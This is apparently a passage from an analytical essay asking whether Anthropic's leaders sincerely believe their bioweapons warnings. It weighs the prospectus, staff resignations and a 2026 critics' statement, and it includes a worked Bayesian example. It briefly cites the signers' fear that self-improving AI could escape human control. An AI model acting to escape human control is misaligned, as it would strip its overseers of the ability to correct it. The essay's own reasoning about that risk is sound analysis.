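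But the prospectus provides almost no evidence of motive. American companies that sell shares must disclose important risks, and investors can sue them over omissions. After three years of public warnings, Anthropic's lawyers would have insisted on that sentence whether or not anyone at the company believed it. The timing of its other warnings is not much better evidence. Amodei described the bioweapons risk to the Senate more than three years before the offering, and a company that warns constantly will also do so when it sells shares.

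A company can sincerely believe in a danger that it uses to sell its products. Volvo has sold cars on their safety for decades, and people don't take this as a sign that its engineers doubt the risk of crashes.

### Staff who quit, and the November 2026 statement

A company's conduct results from decisions by founders, managers, directors and investors who may disagree, so a company can act insincerely even when most of its people are sincere. The resignations of 2026 suggest that something like this happened at Anthropic.

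Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February. His work had included defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In his farewell letter, which ArcaMax quotes, he wrote that the world was in peril, "and not just from AI, or bioweapons". Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September and accused the company of recklessness for continuing to develop advanced AI. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters.

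People who quit a company about to go public usually give up a good salary and any unvested shares. They may gain some fame, but they also show future employers that they might resign in protest. These departures seem unlikely to be part of a marketing plan, because a company faking its fears would not want employees to take them more seriously than it did. They are good evidence that at least some staff believed the warnings, and evidence from insiders that the company was not acting on those beliefs. Coxon's main concern, however, was advanced AI itself rather than its use by terrorists.

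The founders' reasons for leaving OpenAI in 2021 are a weaker guide each year to how Anthropic will behave, as people leave and the company grows. According to Nolan, most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, but by November 2026 it had more than 5,000 people. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

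Outsiders who share the founders' fears had also turned against the company. On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). Its signers accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the signers as a rare coalition. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economics Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

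The signatories are so varied that they cannot all mean the same thing. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside several leaders of groups that want AI development paused. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, so both had some interest in weakening Anthropic. Most of the academics had no such interest. The many eminent signatories show that distrust of Anthropic is widespread and respectable, but they provide no new facts about what the company's leaders believe.

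The charges vary in quality. There is a real tension between warning about self-improving AI and building it. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organizers also claim Anthropic presented such AI to investors as a core advantage. The signers' complaint that the company "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair, because Anthropic announced the February change and explained it at length. In the statement, the signers make no charge about biological weapons and do not accuse Anthropic of inventing any danger. Many of them think the danger is greater than Anthropic admits in practice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed".

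Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company was trying to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer could also succeed commercially.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule can combine conflicting evidence. An analyst starts with the odds that a claim is true. For each piece of evidence, the analyst estimates how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false, and multiplies the odds by that ratio.

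Illustrative numbers can show how Anthropic's conduct bears on whether its leaders sincerely believe their weapons warning, starting from even odds of 1 to 1. If sincere founders were three times as likely as insincere ones to give early warnings, the early warnings raise the odds to 3 to 1. If a sincere company was four times as likely to refuse the Pentagon's contract terms, the refusal raises the odds to 12 to 1. If an insincere company was three times as likely to drop its commitment to pause, dropping it lowers the odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent.

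Much of that result depends on the refusal, which may not belong in the calculation because it had nothing to do with pathogens. The refusal shows that Anthropic's leaders would give up money for a principle, which is some reason to trust them generally. If it isn't evidence of what they believe about CBRN weapons, its ratio is 1 to 1, the calculation becomes 3 divided by 3, and the probability returns to 50 percent.

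If the biology restrictions on Fable 5 count 2 to 1 in favor of sincerity, they raise the probability that the company was sincere from 50 percent to 67 percent. But multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. A company that had decided early to build a reputation for caution might give the warnings and restrict the model for that same reason, and the restrictions would then count for less than 2 to 1.

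### Belief shaped by interest

People often sincerely believe what benefits them, so a company may well make self-serving claims without lying, a possibility that the choice between a sincere company and an insincere one also leaves out. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, criticized this kind of self-persuasion when he described the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

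The example can include this by separating sincere leaders whose beliefs had followed their interests from those whose beliefs had not. With even odds overall, insincerity starts with a weight of 2 and each kind of sincerity with a weight of 1. This version leaves out the Pentagon refusal. Both kinds of sincere founder were equally likely to give the early warnings. But leaders whose beliefs had followed their interests would have been as ready as cynics to drop an expensive commitment, because they would have found what seemed to them good reasons to do so.

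| What Anthropic's leaders believe | Starting weight | Early warnings | Dropped commitment | Final weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warning, independently of their interests | 1 | × 3 | × 1 | 3 | 17% |
| The warning, in a form shaped by their interests | 1 | × 3 | × 3 | 9 | 50% |
| Not the warning | 2 | × 1 | × 3 | 6 | 33% |

On these numbers, there is a 67 percent chance that the leaders believe their warning, but only a 17 percent chance that they believe it independently of what they stand to gain. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the pattern holds more generally. When a company bends its principles because they have become expensive, that is much stronger evidence against disinterested belief than against belief of any kind.

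If a company's leaders think the world is safer when they stay at the frontier, they will tend to hire and promote people who agree, and people who stop agreeing, as Coxon did, will tend to leave. After a few years the remaining staff may be entirely honest and almost unanimous, but their agreement will be poor evidence that they are right.

Belief of this kind also affects which dangers a company stresses and which remedies it prefers. Anthropic's leaders might sincerely fear an engineered epidemic and still find it easier to see the risk in a competitor's open model than in their own next release. Observers will learn more from acts where belief and interest conflict. In February 2026, Anthropic retained a promise to hold back a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. A long delay under that promise would be such an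 act. Anthropic would have to decide for itself that it was clearly ahead, under scrutiny from its shareholders.
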